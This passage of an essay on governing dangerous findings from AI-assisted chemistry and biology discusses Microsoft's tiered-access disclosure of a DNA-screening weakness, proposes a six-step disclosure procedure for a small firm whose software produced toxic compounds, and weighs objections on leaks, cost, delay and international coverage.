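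The proposal would only partly suit the Ohio firm. The researchers expected most early reports to come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models, and the firm's software is nothing like those models. But their example of the biological tool shows that they didn't mean to exclude specialised software, and a coordinator that already had chemists to consult could handle a report about sheep dip with little extra work.

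### How Microsoft shared a dangerous finding

Microsoft and its partners followed a similar sequence without a government coordinator. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, led the team that exposed the weakness in DNA-order screening. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, a fix went to suppliers around the world, and *Science* published the team's paper on 2 October 2025.

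The people who could repair the weakness were already involved. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. An industry consortium on screening had more than 40 member companies, so a warning could reach many of them quickly.

Publication was harder, because other scientists needed the data to check the work and an attacker might have wanted the same data. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the team's solution, tiered access. The team sorted its material by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), handles requests for the material. Applicants state who they are, where they work and why they want it, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they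 get it.

Scientists can still test a claim when data are withheld from the public. *The dual use of research ethics committees* argues that researchers can often confirm results without full openness about the dangerous parts. The Microsoft arrangement also provides a system for passing the details to the right people, which nobody was willing to run during the dispute over H5N1 influenza. Scientists whom the committee turns down have at least had their request considered by someone other than the author, unlike those who wrote to Ekins.

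The arrangement is not fully independent, since one of the project's contributors, Tessa Alexanian, came from IBBIS. Spiez Laboratory had a similar connection to Ekins's article. The connection is probably less of a problem here, because the committee judges strangers who ask for data, not whether its colleagues should have done the work.

Microsoft also had an easier problem than many holders will have, because a modest number of suppliers could install a fix, much as a software company does. No one can fix the human body's vulnerability to a nerve agent, so if a chemist followed the same steps, the defenders might be able to do much less.

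### A procedure for nine people

The Ohio firm has no industry consortium to call, but it could agree on a procedure before it needs one. It would have to make one employee responsible for it, and find an outside adviser who understands poisons, owns no shares in the firm and will not be an author of any paper. Suppose that the software has just produced its list of compounds:

1. **Stop.** Any employee can halt the work, and nobody ranks or tests the compounds. The chief executive can't restart it until she has heard from the adviser.
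2. **Secure the material.** The responsible employee moves the only copy to an encrypted computer with no internet connection and writes down who has seen it. If nobody can say who would ever need the list, the firm deletes it.
3. **Consult someone independent.** The responsible employee describes the result to the adviser without sending the compounds. The adviser gives a written opinion within a few days.
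4. **Notify defenders.** Either the chief executive or the adviser can decide to warn a government office, and through it the doctors who would treat victims. The warning describes the danger but not how to produce it.
5. **Decide what to publish.** The chief executive, the adviser and a second outsider from a different field vote on each part of the discovery, and the majority decides.
6. **Record the reasons.** The responsible employee writes down each decision, who disagreed and what would change it. The adviser keeps a copy without the dangerous details, and they all look at it again after a year.

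One person can send a private warning, but releasing details takes two votes out of three. The threshold is higher for release because nobody could recall a published method, whereas an unnecessary warning to a few officials does little harm. The vote is by majority so that the most cautious person has no veto.

The firm should ask its adviser narrow questions, such as who could make these compounds and who could prepare for them. EvolutionaryScale, the protein-model company, asked its outside reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. Its representative, Nick Sofroniew, told the National Academies workshop that these reviewers agreed fairly easily, whereas the reviewers of the Microsoft work had disagreed widely. But narrow questions may miss an unfamiliar danger, so the adviser should be free to raise other questions.

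A procedure triggered by an alarming result would have started too late at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, because Ekins set out to produce such a result. The 2012 American policy on dual-use research tried to catch dangerous projects when scientists proposed them, partly because nobody can control a finished manuscript, as *One Study, Two Paths* explains. A firm should likewise call its adviser as soon as anyone suggests looking for something dangerous.

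An adviser might have asked Ekins whether his talk needed real poisons. EvolutionaryScale uses peaceful stand-in tasks to show what its models can do. Ekins could similarly have shown how easily his software can be redirected by having it search for a harmless property, such as a bitter taste. The audience would have been less shocked and the warning perhaps less persuasive, but there would have been no list of poisons to guard.

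The table assumes that he went ahead anyway.

| Step | Who decides | What would have changed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any employee | Little, since both men stopped after the first run |
| Secure the material | The responsible employee | Urbina guarded the file carefully, but somebody would have had to justify keeping it |
| Consult someone independent | The responsible employee | An expert with no link to Spiez would have given an opinion on the talk and the article |
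| Notify defenders | The chief executive or the adviser | American officials could have heard months before the article appeared |
| Decide what to publish | A majority of the chief executive and two outsiders | Perhaps fewer details, or no article |
| Record the reasons | The responsible employee | The White House would have received a refusal with written reasons and a date for review |

The White House might still not have received the list. But if Ekins had already discussed such a request with an adviser, he could have offered something between handing over a copy and refusing. For example, a government chemist could have inspected the list at the company, or officials could have named compounds that worried them and asked whether the list included them.

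Nothing would have legally compelled Ekins to follow the procedure. An owner can promise in the adviser's contract to respect the vote and still break the contract. But he would have to overrule someone knowingly, and the adviser would have a record of it.

### Objections to sharing

Everyone who learns a secret can leak it. If each person with the full list has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the risk of a leak is about 2 per cent with two people and about 20 per cent with 22, the number who read the H5N1 papers in Geneva. The procedure for the Ohio firm mostly avoids this risk, because the outsiders get a description and only the firm keeps the compounds.

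That reply fails when the idea itself is the dangerous part, because a skilled scientist may then find the methods obvious, as Miller and Selgelid warn. The firm should then consult one person with a security clearance, face to face, and involve the second outsider only if it wants to publish. Consulting one adviser adds a small risk of a leak, but that seems worth accepting to avoid a decision based on one person's mistake.

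Reviewers may also come to serve the people they review. An adviser who wants more work from a firm has a reason to approve its plans, and the firm may then proceed with more confidence than it would have had alone, as Dr Lin did. The best remedy is for someone else to choose and pay the adviser. A trade association or a funder could keep a list of qualified people and assign them in turn. Miller and Selgelid's independent authority could also audit local committees and overturn their decisions. In a small field where everybody knows everybody, the second outsider may be useful mainly because he doesn't know the people involved.

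If one body must approve everything and meets only once a month, the delay can be disastrous for people who need a warning tonight. This objection is much weaker against a procedure that separates the warning from the paper. The procedure also needs deadlines. The researchers who proposed coordinated disclosure cite a 2022 American law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. If the Ohio firm's adviser hasn't answered in that time, the warning should go out without him. But his silence shouldn't count as permission to publish the method, and another adviser should take over.

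Some defenders will need the details of a discovery as well as a warning. A laboratory can't test an antidote against a poison it knows only by description, a problem that also arose with the botulinum toxin. A committee like the one at IBBIS should therefore be in place before the discovery, so that a vetted laboratory can get the details within days.

Small firms may not be able to afford any of this. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, told the National Academies workshop that controlled access to biological AI tools would be expensive. She said independent academics and small start-ups didn't have the resources, so government funders had an important role. Her organisation leads the Bio Funders Compact, launched in 2024, which encourages governments, foundations and venture capitalists to review a project's biological risks before funding it. Ekins's company had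 received millions of dollars in federal funding, so this kind of review would have been practical if it had also covered chemical risks.

A shared office would be cheaper still for the firms that use it. According to the 2024 proposal, a coordinator with 15 staff would need about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which is a lot for a nine-person firm but very little for a government. The Ohio firm would pay only for the phone call and its employees' time.

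No single body covers every country, and this is the hardest objection to answer. *Antipodal Biosecurity* argued in 2014 that the World Health Organization lacked both the resources and the will to govern research, so states had to act on their own. States have acted differently from one another. For example, when Miller and Selgelid wrote, Australia's government had wider powers than America's to classify research it had not funded. National rules can also change before people have learned to follow them. The American policy of 2024 was short-lived, and Gillum, Knight and Vogel held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers on how to carry it out.

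Shared arrangements can help even if some countries stay out, because each holder that joins is one fewer that might disclose on its own judgement. Some of these arrangements already cross borders. The publishers and editors who met at the WHO in September 2025 wanted to assess risky papers in more similar ways, though they recognised that authors can publish by other routes. Microsoft's repair reached DNA suppliers in many countries without a treaty. It can obstruct a misuser whose government has no rules, provided he has to order from a supplier that installed it. The sheep-dip compounds have no such checkpoint, so a warning about them would have to reach poison specialists in each country separately.
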